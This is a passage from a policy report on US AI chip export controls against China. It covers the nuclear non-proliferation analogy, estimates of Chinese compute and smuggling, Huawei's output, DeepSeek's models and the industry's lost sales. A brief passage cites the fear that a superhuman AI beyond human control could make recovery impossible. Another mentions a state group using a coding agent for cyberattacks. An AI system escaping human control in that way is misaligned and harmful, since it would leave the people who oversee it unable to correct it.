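| Buyers | Governments and the nuclear industry | Companies in almost every industry |
| International rules | A treaty and inspectors | National export laws |

Chips are easier to control than nuclear materials and equipment in some of these respects. They have fewer suppliers than nuclear equipment, and they go out of date so quickly that a country cannot build a lasting stockpile. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang add that engineers can change chips, unlike uranium. They suggest that a chip could estimate its position from the time signals take to arrive, and shut down if it had crossed a border. Ansari reports estimates that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop mechanisms built into the chip, and another four years to get them into wide use.

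The comparison with nuclear non-proliferation is weakest on copying. Sastry and colleagues observe that a chip is more like the centrifuge that enriches uranium than like the uranium itself. The enriched uranium corresponds to the trained model. A centrifuge plant has to keep running to supply each new bomb, but a developer that has finished training can distribute unlimited copies of the model. Nuclear history gives little guidance here, because a bomb design is of limited use without the material, while a model's weights are the finished product.

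The AI Diffusion Rule widened that gap by exempting published model weights from its controls. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that this exemption would encourage countries in the rule's middle tier to develop open models.

Commercial demand makes enforcement harder too. Few legitimate buyers want highly enriched uranium, so an unexplained order is suspicious, but a hospital, a bank and a video service may all have good reasons to order a thousand AI chips. Inspectors can also infer much less about the purpose of a finished model than about the purpose of enriched uranium.

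The nuclear system also has a bargain that chip controls lack. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries promised not to build nuclear weapons, accepted inspections and got access to peaceful nuclear technology. Belfield proposes a similar "Secure Chips Agreement", in which countries could import the best chips if an international agency found their AI rules adequate. He accepts that countries without access would resent the division, as many resent the one between nuclear and non-nuclear states. But a country could regain access by complying, whereas a Chinese company today cannot qualify to buy a B200 by passing an inspection.

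The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes China as one of five nuclear-weapon states and limits the spread of weapons beyond them, while the chip controls are aimed chiefly at China. The nuclear precedent therefore fits the goal of keeping chips from terrorists, which China shares, better than the goal of keeping them from China.

### Replacing the missing chips

The third premise depends on controlling chipmaking machines as well as chips, as Flynn argued in 2020. Belfield thinks China is years, if not decades, from making the most advanced chips on its own, because the industry's few near-monopolies took decades and trillions of dollars to build.

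However, a replacement does not have to be as good as the original, because a buyer can make up for slower chips by using more of them at a higher cost, as with the H20. A government that regards AI as essential to its security might accept that cost even if a company competing on price might not. The main constraint is then how many chips the country can manufacture.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that treating US chips as a permanent chokepoint is outdated, partly because of smuggling. Ansari also thinks the period when chipmaking is concentrated enough to control is ending. Belfield himself accepts that controls encourage smuggling, more efficient training and independent supply chains. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) credits the controls with a commanding American lead but doubts the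 lead will last.

None of this refutes the premise, because a temporary chokepoint is enough if the important developments in AI come while it lasts. Someone who expects AI to transform warfare within five years has good reason to use the advantage now, while someone who expects the change to take 30 years has to weigh a short delay against a rival industry that could last much longer. Much of the disagreement about chip controls depends on how soon people expect AI to become decisive, and choosing a performance threshold cannot resolve that.

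### What a lead is worth

The military version of the fourth premise is that the United States will be safer if its armed forces have better AI than China's. This is plausible for work that takes a lot of compute, such as searching large amounts of intelligence or attacking many computer networks at once. It is weaker for weapons such as drones that recognize vehicles, which use small models on small chips. Sastry and colleagues accept that restricting large clusters will not limit specialized military AI.

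Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a very large lead can also be dangerous, because a state close to an AI monopoly should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first by cyberattack and, if that failed, perhaps by bombing data centers. They want the great powers to remain vulnerable to one another, as nuclear powers are. On their reasoning, Sullivan's aim of the largest possible lead could make conflict more likely. They also hope that American controls would encourage China to guard its own chips, since neither country gains if terrorists get the chips.

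In the other version of the premise, fewer chips give society time to prepare. Sastry and colleagues suggest that controls on compute may influence when and to whom capabilities spread, but not whether they do. Society would then have to use the delay. Pilz and colleagues describe how it might do so in cybersecurity, where leading developers can use their best models to find and fix flaws before weaker models can exploit them.

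Tests of Kimi K3 suggest that such an opportunity exists. Woodward and Rogoyski report on a July 2026 assessment by government AI institutes in Britain and the United States, which tested models on 41 recent flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. K3 never gained the ability to run code of its choice, while the best closed models did so in about 20 cases on average. On a simulated company network, K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and the strongest closed models did so in six or seven. The testers had turned off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have had less help.

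A defender with access to the best models therefore had an advantage over an attacker using K3. But that advantage helps only if organizations fix the flaws before open models catch up. If the lead is six months and a hospital takes nine to install an update, the hospital is exposed for three months. Woodward and Rogoyski think AI may already be finding flaws faster than organizations can fix them.

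Delaying the spread of advanced AI helps less where attackers have a lasting advantage. Pilz and colleagues give the example of biology, where even a very capable model might not find a cure for a poison that a somewhat weaker model helped to design. Delay only postpones that danger unless governments use the time to control laboratories and materials.

### Building resilience instead

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the most developed case against relying on non-proliferation. They use the term for any policy that limits who can obtain powerful AI, including chip export controls, licenses to build models and bans on open weights. They doubt that governments can enforce such policies for long, because the necessary knowledge is widespread and the cost of reaching a given capability keeps falling. The 27-month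 calculation supports this view. A government can delay the spread of a particular capability but cannot prevent it.

Critics also consider the approach fragile. If safety depends on a few trusted developers keeping control of their models, a single theft or leak can undo it, and society may have no other defenses. When only a few companies supply the models, many products share the same flaws and those companies gain more power. Restrictions can also keep good tools from people trying to defend themselves.

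Narayanan and Kapoor would rather invest in resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Many of the defenses they have in mind work at the point where an attack does its damage. For example, email filters can block fraudulent messages and suppliers of biological materials can check their customers, whether or not AI was involved. Such measures help even if forecasts about AI are wrong.

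Recent cyberattacks give this approach some support. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a 2025 campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent to do an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work against about 30 organizations. AI-run campaigns so far have exploited familiar weaknesses such as default passwords and outdated software, which an organization can fix without knowing which model the attacker used or where its chips came from.

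A US decision in June 2026 also showed how restrictions can hurt defenders. The Commerce Department required Anthropic to get licenses before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it turned the models off for everyone. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning.

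That example concerns access to models, and some of Narayanan and Kapoor's objections apply less to chip controls. Refusing to sell Nvidia's best chips to China does not reduce the number of American developers or force hospitals to depend on the same model. Their concern about concentration would apply more strongly to a worldwide licensing system like the AI Diffusion Rule, which favored large American cloud companies.

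Supporters of controls can also answer that resilience takes time to build, so a government that wants it should welcome delay. Pilz and colleagues recommend overseeing the biggest developers first, then having defenses ready before dangerous abilities spread. Resilience also offers little against a rival army, because email filters and updated software protect a country from many cyberattacks but do not offset an opponent's advantage in planning or intelligence.

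The deepest disagreement is about whether society could recover from an AI disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy gradually, as electricity did, giving people time to learn from accidents and adapt. Scher and colleagues fear that a superhuman system beyond human control could make recovery impossible. On this view, resilience would come too late, and delaying one country would not be enough because the danger would remain wherever developers still had the chips.

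## What the evidence shows about China's computing power and models

If US chip controls work as their supporters hope, Chinese companies should get fewer chips, have less computing power and release models later than they otherwise would. Researchers have estimated how many chips these companies get and how much computing power they have, and have measured how far Chinese models trail American ones. They have much less evidence on how much of the difference the controls caused.

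### Legal purchases

Before October 2022, Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's best chips. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates that they bought about 198,000 A100s in that period. An A100 has less than a third of an H100's TPP, so these chips amount to about 62,000 H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same peak speed.

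Legal sales continued after the controls began because Nvidia redesigned its chips. Suppliers legally delivered about one million Nvidia chips to China in 2024, according to *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, by the research institute Epoch AI. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips that year.

China imported nearly $18 billion of H20s before the US government restricted them in April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Epoch counts these as about 220,000 H100-equivalents. Each H20 has 15 percent of an H100's TPP, so the figure implies about 1.5 million chips, with as much combined memory bandwidth as 1.75 million H100s would have. H100-equivalents therefore give a fair idea of how much the H20s added to China's capacity for training models but greatly understate how much they added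 to its capacity for running them.

Legal sales then almost stopped. When Washington allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, the Chinese government restricted imports of the chip. Something similar happened with the H200. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports House Foreign Affairs Committee figures showing that Chinese companies sought 3.4 million H200s and MI325Xs from December 2025 to May 2026. The Commerce Department approved 879,000, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. On Epoch's estimates, China had about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the approved chips would have increased that total by nearly half. But in July 2026 a Commerce official told the committee that very few had shipped, and Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

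Nvidia still earned $7.9 billion, about 8 percent of its revenue, from customers headquartered in China in the quarter to July 26, 2026, according to Observer. The figure is based on where customers have their headquarters, not where they use the chips, so it does not measure how many AI chips entered China.

### Huawei's output

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, while Nvidia's output will rise from 4.5 million to 5.9 million. The gap in computing power is much wider. Huawei's 2026 chips come to about 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4 percent as much computing power. Even at the extremes of Epoch's uncertainty, it would produce only 6 percent as much.

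One of the two sets of controls that hold Huawei back prevents its manufacturer, the Chinese foundry SMIC, from buying the most advanced lithography machines. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, roughly half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia's newest chips use. Epoch expects SMIC to remain a generation or more behind through 2030.

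The tighter limit at present comes from the controls on HBM. Epoch worked out Huawei's likely 2026 production by estimating how many chips each source of memory could supply:

| Chip | Estimated units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably from the Chinese company CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Remaining stock of Samsung HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
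| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Only about one chip in six would use Chinese HBM. Epoch expects Chinese HBM production to grow quickly, cutting Nvidia's advantage in usable memory from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory would grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. Together, these give a gap of about 99-fold in 2028, so with Chinese HBM alone Huawei would produce about 1 percent as much computing power as Nvidia.

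Huawei's earlier output also depended on foreign parts. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, attributes Huawei's production in 2024 and 2025 to a stock of dies that TSMC had made. Without them, Huawei would have produced far fewer chips. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to have enough capacity to replace the TSMC dies once they ran out, leaving memory as the main shortage.

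US officials have used much higher estimates. In a letter to the Commerce secretary, the House Select Committee on China (2025) disputed a reported official forecast that Huawei could make "a few million" Ascend 910Cs in 2026. Officials also reportedly found that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72. But the Huawei system links 384 chips and Nvidia's links 72, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much computing power Huawei can supply overall.

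Some critics of H200 sales exaggerate how far Huawei trails Nvidia. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei still can't match Nvidia on AI chips, says CFR report* quotes a Council on Foreign Relations claim that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's output by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's. On Epoch's figures, a 13-fold increase would bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's 2026 output, and a hundredfold increase would put it well ahead of Nvidia. Huawei's memory supply is far too small for even a 13-fold increase.

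Other Chinese companies add to the total. Ryan Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, cites estimates that Cambricon shipped 142,000 AI chips in 2025 and that Iluvatar CoreX had delivered about 52,000 by mid-2025. Developers cannot easily combine chips from different makers in one training run, but they can use them separately for experiments or for answering users.

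### Smuggled chips

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 AI chips to China in 2024, with a 90 percent chance that the true number was between 20,000 and 800,000. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) notes that six news outlets had independently reported large-scale smuggling.

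Epoch's estimate of chip smuggling into China is the most detailed. Epoch first listed the chips that indictments and news reports alleged had left the legal supply chain in 2024 and 2025, about 157,000 chips or 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases, assuming that authorities and journalists had probably found about a quarter of the smuggling. For a second estimate, it multiplied the number of sellers in China by the chips each seller appeared to handle. Combining the two estimates gave a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, about a third of China's computing power.

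The table gives the estimates in H100-equivalents, with the 90 percent range in brackets. ChinaTalk's figures come from one of its analysts.

| Source | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | No estimate | No estimate |
| ChinaTalk | Uses CNAS's estimate | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

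The three estimates are only partly independent. ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure, and Epoch borrowed CNAS's method and some of its assumptions for the seller-based half of its estimate. The estimates depend most on the share of smuggling that authorities detect, which nobody has measured. The true total is 1.25 times what authorities have found if they detect 80 percent of smuggling, and ten times if they detect 10 percent.

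Trade records provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 100,000 chips at the prices in the largest US indictment, which alleges the diversion of $2.5 billion of servers. Countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons, but this gap is large and is consistent with the other evidence.

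Reports from late 2026 add cases that Epoch's estimate could not include. In November, press reports alleged that one network had moved about 240,000 restricted chips. That would be more than all the cases on Epoch's list combined, although it may overlap with some of them, and no court has tested the allegation. Reporters have confirmed much smaller numbers from documents. *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang*, by Zhao, Wee and colleagues, describes Chinese corporate filings that list nearly 400 servers with restricted Nvidia chips, or about 3,200 chips at the usual eight per server. Most contained H100s and H200s, and 28 contained Blackwell chips, the family that includes the B200. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* reports that loan documents from a Shanghai data center list a rack of 72 Blackwell chips.

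### China's share of the world's computing power

Epoch estimated in October 2026 that 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including Chinese-made chips. Epoch used customs records and production data, so a Chinese company's chips in Malaysia count toward Malaysia's share.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* instead sorts chips by the company that owns them, so rented chips count toward the cloud company. Its figure for China covers chips sold to companies based there, wherever the chips are, and leaves out smuggled chips. On this measure, Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's main source of computing power after H20 sales stopped, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. That comparison uses peak speeds, and Huawei's real performance is probably lower because its software is less mature.

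Public data on individual data centers are less complete. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese computing clusters as minimums because they include only systems that researchers have verified. Epoch recently estimated that Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Rented computing power is the largest unknown. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a newsletter post, estimates that Chinese companies could be using from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents from cloud providers. The low figure would add about a third to the two million H100-equivalents in China, and the high one would make the total more than five times as large. The high figure is only an upper limit on what might be available, calculated by subtracting the needs of American developers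 from the chips that American cloud companies own. Still, the ratio of 72 to 10 compares the chips located in each country, and could differ considerably from the ratio of computing power that developers in the two countries use.

### How far Chinese models trail

Epoch combines scores from many tests into one index of ability. In January 2026 it reported that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. It measures the gap as the time between the release of the first American model to reach a given score and the release of a Chinese model that reaches the same score. This excludes models that companies have finished but not yet released.

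In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested three DeepSeek models against four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model won on almost all of them and solved over 20 percent more of the software engineering and hacking tasks than DeepSeek's best. This performance gap at one moment does not translate directly into the number of months DeepSeek was behind.

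The UK AI Security Institute's December 2025 report on trends in AI estimated that open-weight models were about four to eight months behind closed ones. This gap is an imperfect measure of China's lag, though it is often taken as one because many of the best open models are Chinese. American companies also publish weights, and Chinese companies keep some of their best models closed. In mid-2024 one of the strongest open models was Llama 3.1, from the American company Meta, so the gap between open and closed models could narrow without any change in China's position.

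Kimi K3's poor results at exploiting flaws in Chrome suggest that a model can be only slightly behind on average in general tests and still be far behind in the abilities that most concern governments.

The best Chinese models have a measured lag of about seven months behind American ones, less than China's shortage of computing power would suggest. If a sevenfold shortage fully held those models back, algorithms that halved the required computation every eight months would take about 23 months to make up the difference. Chinese developers may concentrate more of their chips on a few models, rent more chips abroad or learn more from American models than this calculation assumes.

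### DeepSeek

The Chinese developer DeepSeek, run by hedge fund founder Liang Wenfeng, became the main example in this debate after releasing its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, a model trained to reason step by step, in January 2025.

DeepSeek reported training V3 on 2,048 H800s for 57 days, or about 2.79 million chip-hours. Assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, it put the cost at $5.576 million. In testimony to a House committee, Gregory Allen of CSIS pointed out that this figure covers only the final training run, not the hundreds of experiments before it. It also excludes the price of buying the chips, which would be about $60 million at roughly $30,000 each.

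Opponents of the controls cite V3 as proof that a Chinese company could build a strong model cheaply despite the restrictions. Allen sees some merit in the claim that the controls failed to restrain China's AI companies, but he rejects the claim that developers no longer need large numbers of advanced chips.

V3 is better evidence against the first version of the controls than against chip limits in general. DeepSeek's H800s could do as much arithmetic as H100s, and its engineers wrote software to work around the slower links. Companies could also keep using the H800s they already had after BIS stopped sales of the chip.

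Supporters of the controls point to cost trends and to what DeepSeek says about its own needs. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which favors chip controls, wrote in January 2025 that DeepSeek's V3 performed nearly as well as American models seven to ten months older. He estimated that efficiency improves fourfold each year, so anyone should have been able to match those older models with a half to a third of the original computation. By that estimate, V3 was a good result that roughly followed the trend.

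DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was restrictions on advanced chips, not money. The technical report for DeepSeek's V3.2, released in December 2025, said the model had less knowledge of the world than leading closed models because it was trained with less computation. That month, US senators said DeepSeek had called its lack of access to advanced American chips its "single biggest impediment", according to Lokmat Times' *Trump's chip export move to China sparks bipartisan outcry* (2025).

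Outsiders still dispute which chips DeepSeek has. In 2025 the company acknowledged owning A100s and using them in early experiments for R1, and said it trained R1 itself on 512 H800s. In February 2026 Reuters reported a US official's claim that DeepSeek had trained its next model on smuggled Blackwell chips, but the official offered no public evidence. If the claim is right, the model would show that enforcement had failed, and it would be little help in judging whether Chinese developers can do without American chips.

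### Chinese chips for training and for serving users

DeepSeek released a preview of its next major model, V4, in April 2026 and said it had optimized the model for Huawei's chips. According to Cunningham, Reuters later reported that DeepSeek had used Huawei's Ascend chips for part of the training. Huawei did not say which part. The distinction matters because the later stages of training, in which the model practices answering questions, are much easier to do on slower chips than the long first stage, which uses trillions of tokens.

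A leaked transcript of a July 2026 meeting with investors has Liang saying that DeepSeek had about 16,000 Huawei chips, worth about 4,000 of Nvidia's newest. Cunningham tested that four-to-one ratio by modeling a range of tasks. For a Huawei Ascend 950 and an Nvidia GB300, a recent Blackwell chip, he found:

| Task or measure | Huawei chips needed to match one Nvidia chip |
|---|---|
| Memory capacity and bandwidth | About 2 |
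| Peak speed, and answering users | About 3 to 5 |
| Training a leading model | About 8 to 10 |

Huawei's chips are much closer to Nvidia's for running models than for training them. Cunningham estimates that DeepSeek's paying customers use about 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day, including the text that the models read. The 16,000 Huawei chips could realistically process 11 to 17 trillion a day if they mostly ran the smaller V4 Flash, but only 3.1 to 4.8 trillion with the larger V4 Pro. DeepSeek could serve those customers with Huawei chips if it steered most of them to Flash. The estimate excludes use of DeepSeek's free chatbot.

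The best evidence of training on Chinese chips comes from Meituan, a food delivery and services company. In June 2026 it said it had trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion weights, on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators. LongCat uses about 48 billion weights for each token, and Meituan trained it on 35 trillion tokens. A common approximation, six operations per active weight per token, gives 6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion, or about 10^25 operations. Cunningham calculates that the cluster could do this in about 33 days and considers Meituan's account plausible, although nobody outside the company can verify it.

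That is a clear change from 2025, when CNAS reported that developers had used Chinese chips to train only two of the models it counted as developed exclusively in China. But LongCat performs at about the level of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, well below the strongest American models. Cunningham estimates that a training run the size of Kimi K3's would take about 49 days on 50,000 Ascend 950s and about five days on the same number of GB300s. He thinks the final run may use a fifth or less of the computing power a developer spends on a model, so a shortage of chips also slows the experiments that come before that run.

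### Shortages, delays and training abroad

Press reports about Chinese developers are consistent with this evidence. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had delayed a successor to R1 after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, and had gone back to Nvidia's for training while using Huawei's to run it. In November 2025 the newspaper reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in data centers in Southeast Asia to get access to Nvidia chips. Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and the second shows why counting only the chips inside China would miss some of the computing power Chinese developers can use.

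Companies have complained most openly about the shortage of chips to serve customers. DeepSeek suspended sales of credit for its paid service in February 2025 because it was short of servers. In November 2025, Tencent told investors that it would spend less on equipment than planned because of the supply of AI chips. Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote large amounts to research. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders in the next three to five years at 20 percent or less.

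By Lin's account, a company that uses its chips to serve customers has fewer for experiments. A shortage can therefore slow later models even when a developer has enough chips for one large training run. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, according to Epoch. This is consistent with limited use of Chinese models, but revenue is a poor measure of use because Chinese companies charge much less and many people run their open models without paying the developer.

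### How much the controls caused

These measurements describe China's position under the controls, and nobody can observe what it would have been without them. Comparing Chinese AI before and after October 2022 would be misleading, because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the first rule, and spending on AI soared in both China and the United States.

Economists often handle this problem with a difference-in-differences design. They would measure how much Chinese developers improved after the controls and subtract how much similar developers elsewhere improved. If Chinese developers had improved by 10 points on some index and the others by 15, the estimated effect would be a loss of 5 points. The estimate is valid only if both groups would otherwise have improved at the same rate and the controls did not affect the comparison group.

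Neither condition is easy to meet here. China has only a handful of leading developers, and few countries have comparable ones. The comparison group was also affected, since chips that Nvidia could not sell in China went to other customers during a worldwide shortage. Chinese and foreign developers learn from one another's published models, which would make the measured effect smaller than the real one. The United States introduced controls on chipmaking equipment at the same time as those on chips, so the design could not separate their effects.

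The start date for measuring the controls' effect is also unclear. Serious restrictions began only in October 2023 for training chips and only in April 2025 for chips used to run models. A study that treated October 2022 as the start of an effective restriction would include a year when chips' arithmetic performance was nearly unrestricted, and would probably underestimate the effect.

Weak enforcement further complicates the comparison, because poor results from barely enforced controls do not show what strict enforcement would achieve. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers supplied about a third of China's computing power by the end of 2025. Shepardson and Freifeld report that Representative Gregory Meeks complained in July 2026 that the Commerce Department had added no Chinese company to an export control list since the previous October, the longest gap in more than a decade.

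The Chinese government restricted imports of the H20 when American companies could again sell the chip, so some of China's shortage since mid-2025 comes from Beijing's effort to build up domestic suppliers. That effort may be a response to the US controls, in which case a full estimate of the controls' effects would include it. But the US government could not end that part of the shortage by approving more export licenses.

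The applications for H200s are the best direct evidence that the limits on supply matter. Chinese companies asked for 3.4 million H200s and MI325Xs in about six months, almost four times Huawei's estimated 2026 output in H100-equivalents. Some probably asked for more than they needed because they expected officials to cut their requests. Even half that number would be far more than Chinese suppliers could replace, so the controls have probably reduced China's computing power substantially. The effect on its best models is much less certain, because developers can use whatever chips they have for those models first.

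Stockpiles have also delayed the effect of the controls on chipmaking. Huawei built its 2025 chips largely from stockpiled TSMC dies and Korean memory, so the December 2024 control on memory had little time to reduce its output. Epoch assumes that Huawei will use up those stocks in 2026, so Huawei's 2027 output should be a better test of the manufacturing controls, unless smugglers can replace the memory.

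## Lost sales and the research they pay for

The chip industry's economic objection to export controls begins with lost sales. American companies have delivered very few of the H200s and MI325Xs that Chinese buyers asked for. Companies that sell less have less to spend on research, so their next products arrive later, and their workers and suppliers lose out too. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), the industry's trade group, told BIS that American chip companies earn about 70 percent of their revenue overseas and spend about 20 percent of revenue on research and development. At that rate, $10 billion of lost sales would cut research and development spending by about $2 billion.

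### Forecasts of the damage

In 2020 the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) forecast how two policies would affect American chip companies. The Semiconductor Industry Association commissioned the study, but BCG took sole responsibility for the conclusions. If Washington only kept its existing restrictions on listed Chinese companies such as Huawei, BCG expected American companies to lose 16 percent of their revenue and 8 percentage points of world market share within three to five years. If Washington banned all chip sales to Chinese customers, BCG expected them to lose 37 percent of revenue and 18 points of share. It estimated that the industry would lose 15,000 to 40,000 skilled jobs.

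Washington's actual policy fell between BCG's two scenarios. It kept the listings and added controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. American companies had 45 to 50 percent of the world market when BCG wrote, so even its milder forecast implied a share of about 40 percent by now. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) puts their 2024 share at 50.4 percent. BCG did not foresee the boom in AI chips, which American companies dominate. The controls may still have reduced their sales, but the overall decline in market share that BCG predicted did not happen.

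BCG also pointed to falling sales after the United States restricted Huawei in May 2019. In each of the next three quarters, the leading American chip companies reported a median revenue decline of 4 to 9 percent. But world chip sales fell by about 12 percent in 2019, largely because of a glut of memory chips, so the restrictions can account for only part of the decline.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, has said that losing all sales to China would reduce American chip companies' revenue by $83 billion a year and eliminate 124,000 jobs. The revenue figure is probably BCG's forecast of a 37 percent loss, converted to dollars. The Chamber's fact sheet cites BCG's study, and $83 billion is 37 percent of about $224 billion, which is close to the companies' 2018 revenue.

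ITIF, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, is a Washington research institute that technology companies help to fund. It modeled four hypothetical cases, in which American companies lose all, half, a quarter or a tenth of their Chinese sales. The table gives its estimates for the first year, compared with 2024:

| Share of Chinese sales lost | Lost revenue | Lost research spending | Lost jobs in the chip industry | Lost jobs elsewhere in the US |
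|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | $77 billion | $14 billion | Over 80,000 | Almost 500,000 |
| Half | $38 billion | $7 billion | Over 40,000 | Over 200,000 |
| A quarter | $19 billion | $3 billion | About 20,000 | Over 100,000 |
| A tenth | $8 billion | $1 billion | Over 8,000 | Almost 50,000 |

ITIF produced these figures by multiplication. It assumed that companies always spend 17.7 percent of revenue on research, as they did in 2024, and 17.7 percent of $77 billion is about $14 billion. The percentage of chip industry jobs lost likewise matches the percentage of revenue lost, and ITIF added 5.7 lost jobs elsewhere for each one. Because ITIF assumed that lower sales reduce research and employment, its figures are not evidence that they do.

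ITIF also assumed that the United States would not use its foreign direct product rule, so foreign companies would take over all the lost sales. Washington does use that rule for AI chips, so a foreign company that makes them with American technology can't freely replace Nvidia in China.

The world chip market has grown faster than ITIF forecast. ITIF expected that, without decoupling, American companies would earn $396 billion after five years, or 48 percent of the world market, which implies a market of about $825 billion. World sales reached about $792 billion in 2025, according to ITIF's *Economic Consequences of Section 232 Tariffs on Semiconductor Imports* (2026). More than four-fifths of the growth that ITIF had expected over five years came in the first year.

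### American suppliers after their customers were listed

The best evidence on actual losses comes from *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a paper by economists at the Federal Reserve and the University of Massachusetts Amherst. It studied American companies whose Chinese customers BIS had put on one of its lists, mainly the Entity List. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* called it the only prominent study that measured what the controls cost the American chip industry, although the paper covers suppliers in many industries.

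Researchers compared each affected supplier with companies of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had no listed customers. They followed both groups from three years before a listing to three years after it. Affected suppliers stopped selling to the listed customers, as the government intended. The suppliers did not find enough new customers in the United States or allied countries to make up for the lost sales, and their revenue, profits and employment fell relative to the comparison group.

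The best-known result is a loss of $130 billion in market value. Crosignani and colleagues examined 250 listings that affected 156 suppliers and compared each supplier's share price with what general market movements would predict, from ten trading days before the announcement to 20 after. Share prices fell by an average of 2.5 percent relative to that prediction, or $857 million per supplier. These figures reflect investors' estimate of all future losses, so they are not directly comparable with a year's lost sales.

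Averaging the share prices of many companies reduces the effect of unrelated news, which can dominate the price of a single share. Nvidia's shares fell 29 percent in the month to mid-November 2026, according to Observer, when its chief executive resigned and investors were also worried about new export rules and AI spending.

For most of their tests on revenue and employment, Crosignani and colleagues counted only listings that noticeably hurt the supplier's share price, which excluded 17 of the 156 suppliers. They report similar but less precise results with those included. A more important limit is that their company accounts end in 2022, so the study measures the effects of listing particular buyers before the AI boom. It shows that the first step of the industry's argument can be right, but gives little idea of how much the thresholds for AI chips have cost.

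Affected suppliers also did not significantly cut their capital spending, which weakens the argument that lost sales lead to lower investment. The economists take this as a sign that the listings left long-term investment opportunities largely intact.

### Nvidia before and after the H20 restriction

Nvidia has an obvious interest in lighter controls, but it also has legal duties to give investors accurate figures. Its annual reports show that sales to China, including Hong Kong, grew after the controls began while falling as a share of the total:

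| Financial year ending in January | Total revenue | Revenue from China | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $26.9 billion | $7.1 billion | 26 percent |
| 2023 | $27.0 billion | $5.8 billion | 21 percent |
| 2024 | $60.9 billion | $10.3 billion | 17 percent |
| 2025 | $130.5 billion | $17.1 billion | 13 percent |

These figures are based on customers' billing addresses and include gaming cards and other products the controls don't cover. The redesigned A800, H800 and H20 account for much of the growth.

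The April 2025 license requirement did much more immediate damage. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the requirement took effect, and told investors that it could not ship another $2.5 billion. It also took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold chips and materials it had committed to buy. For the following quarter, it forecast revenue of $45 billion, which it said would have been about $8 billion higher without the restriction. The lost sales total about $10.5 billion, roughly a tenth of the revenue Nvidia would otherwise have had in those six months.

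The $8 billion was a forecast of what Chinese customers would have bought, and later events make such forecasts less reliable. In the quarter to October 2025, Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s. US controls alone cannot explain such low sales, because by then Washington had agreed to allow sales and Beijing was discouraging them.

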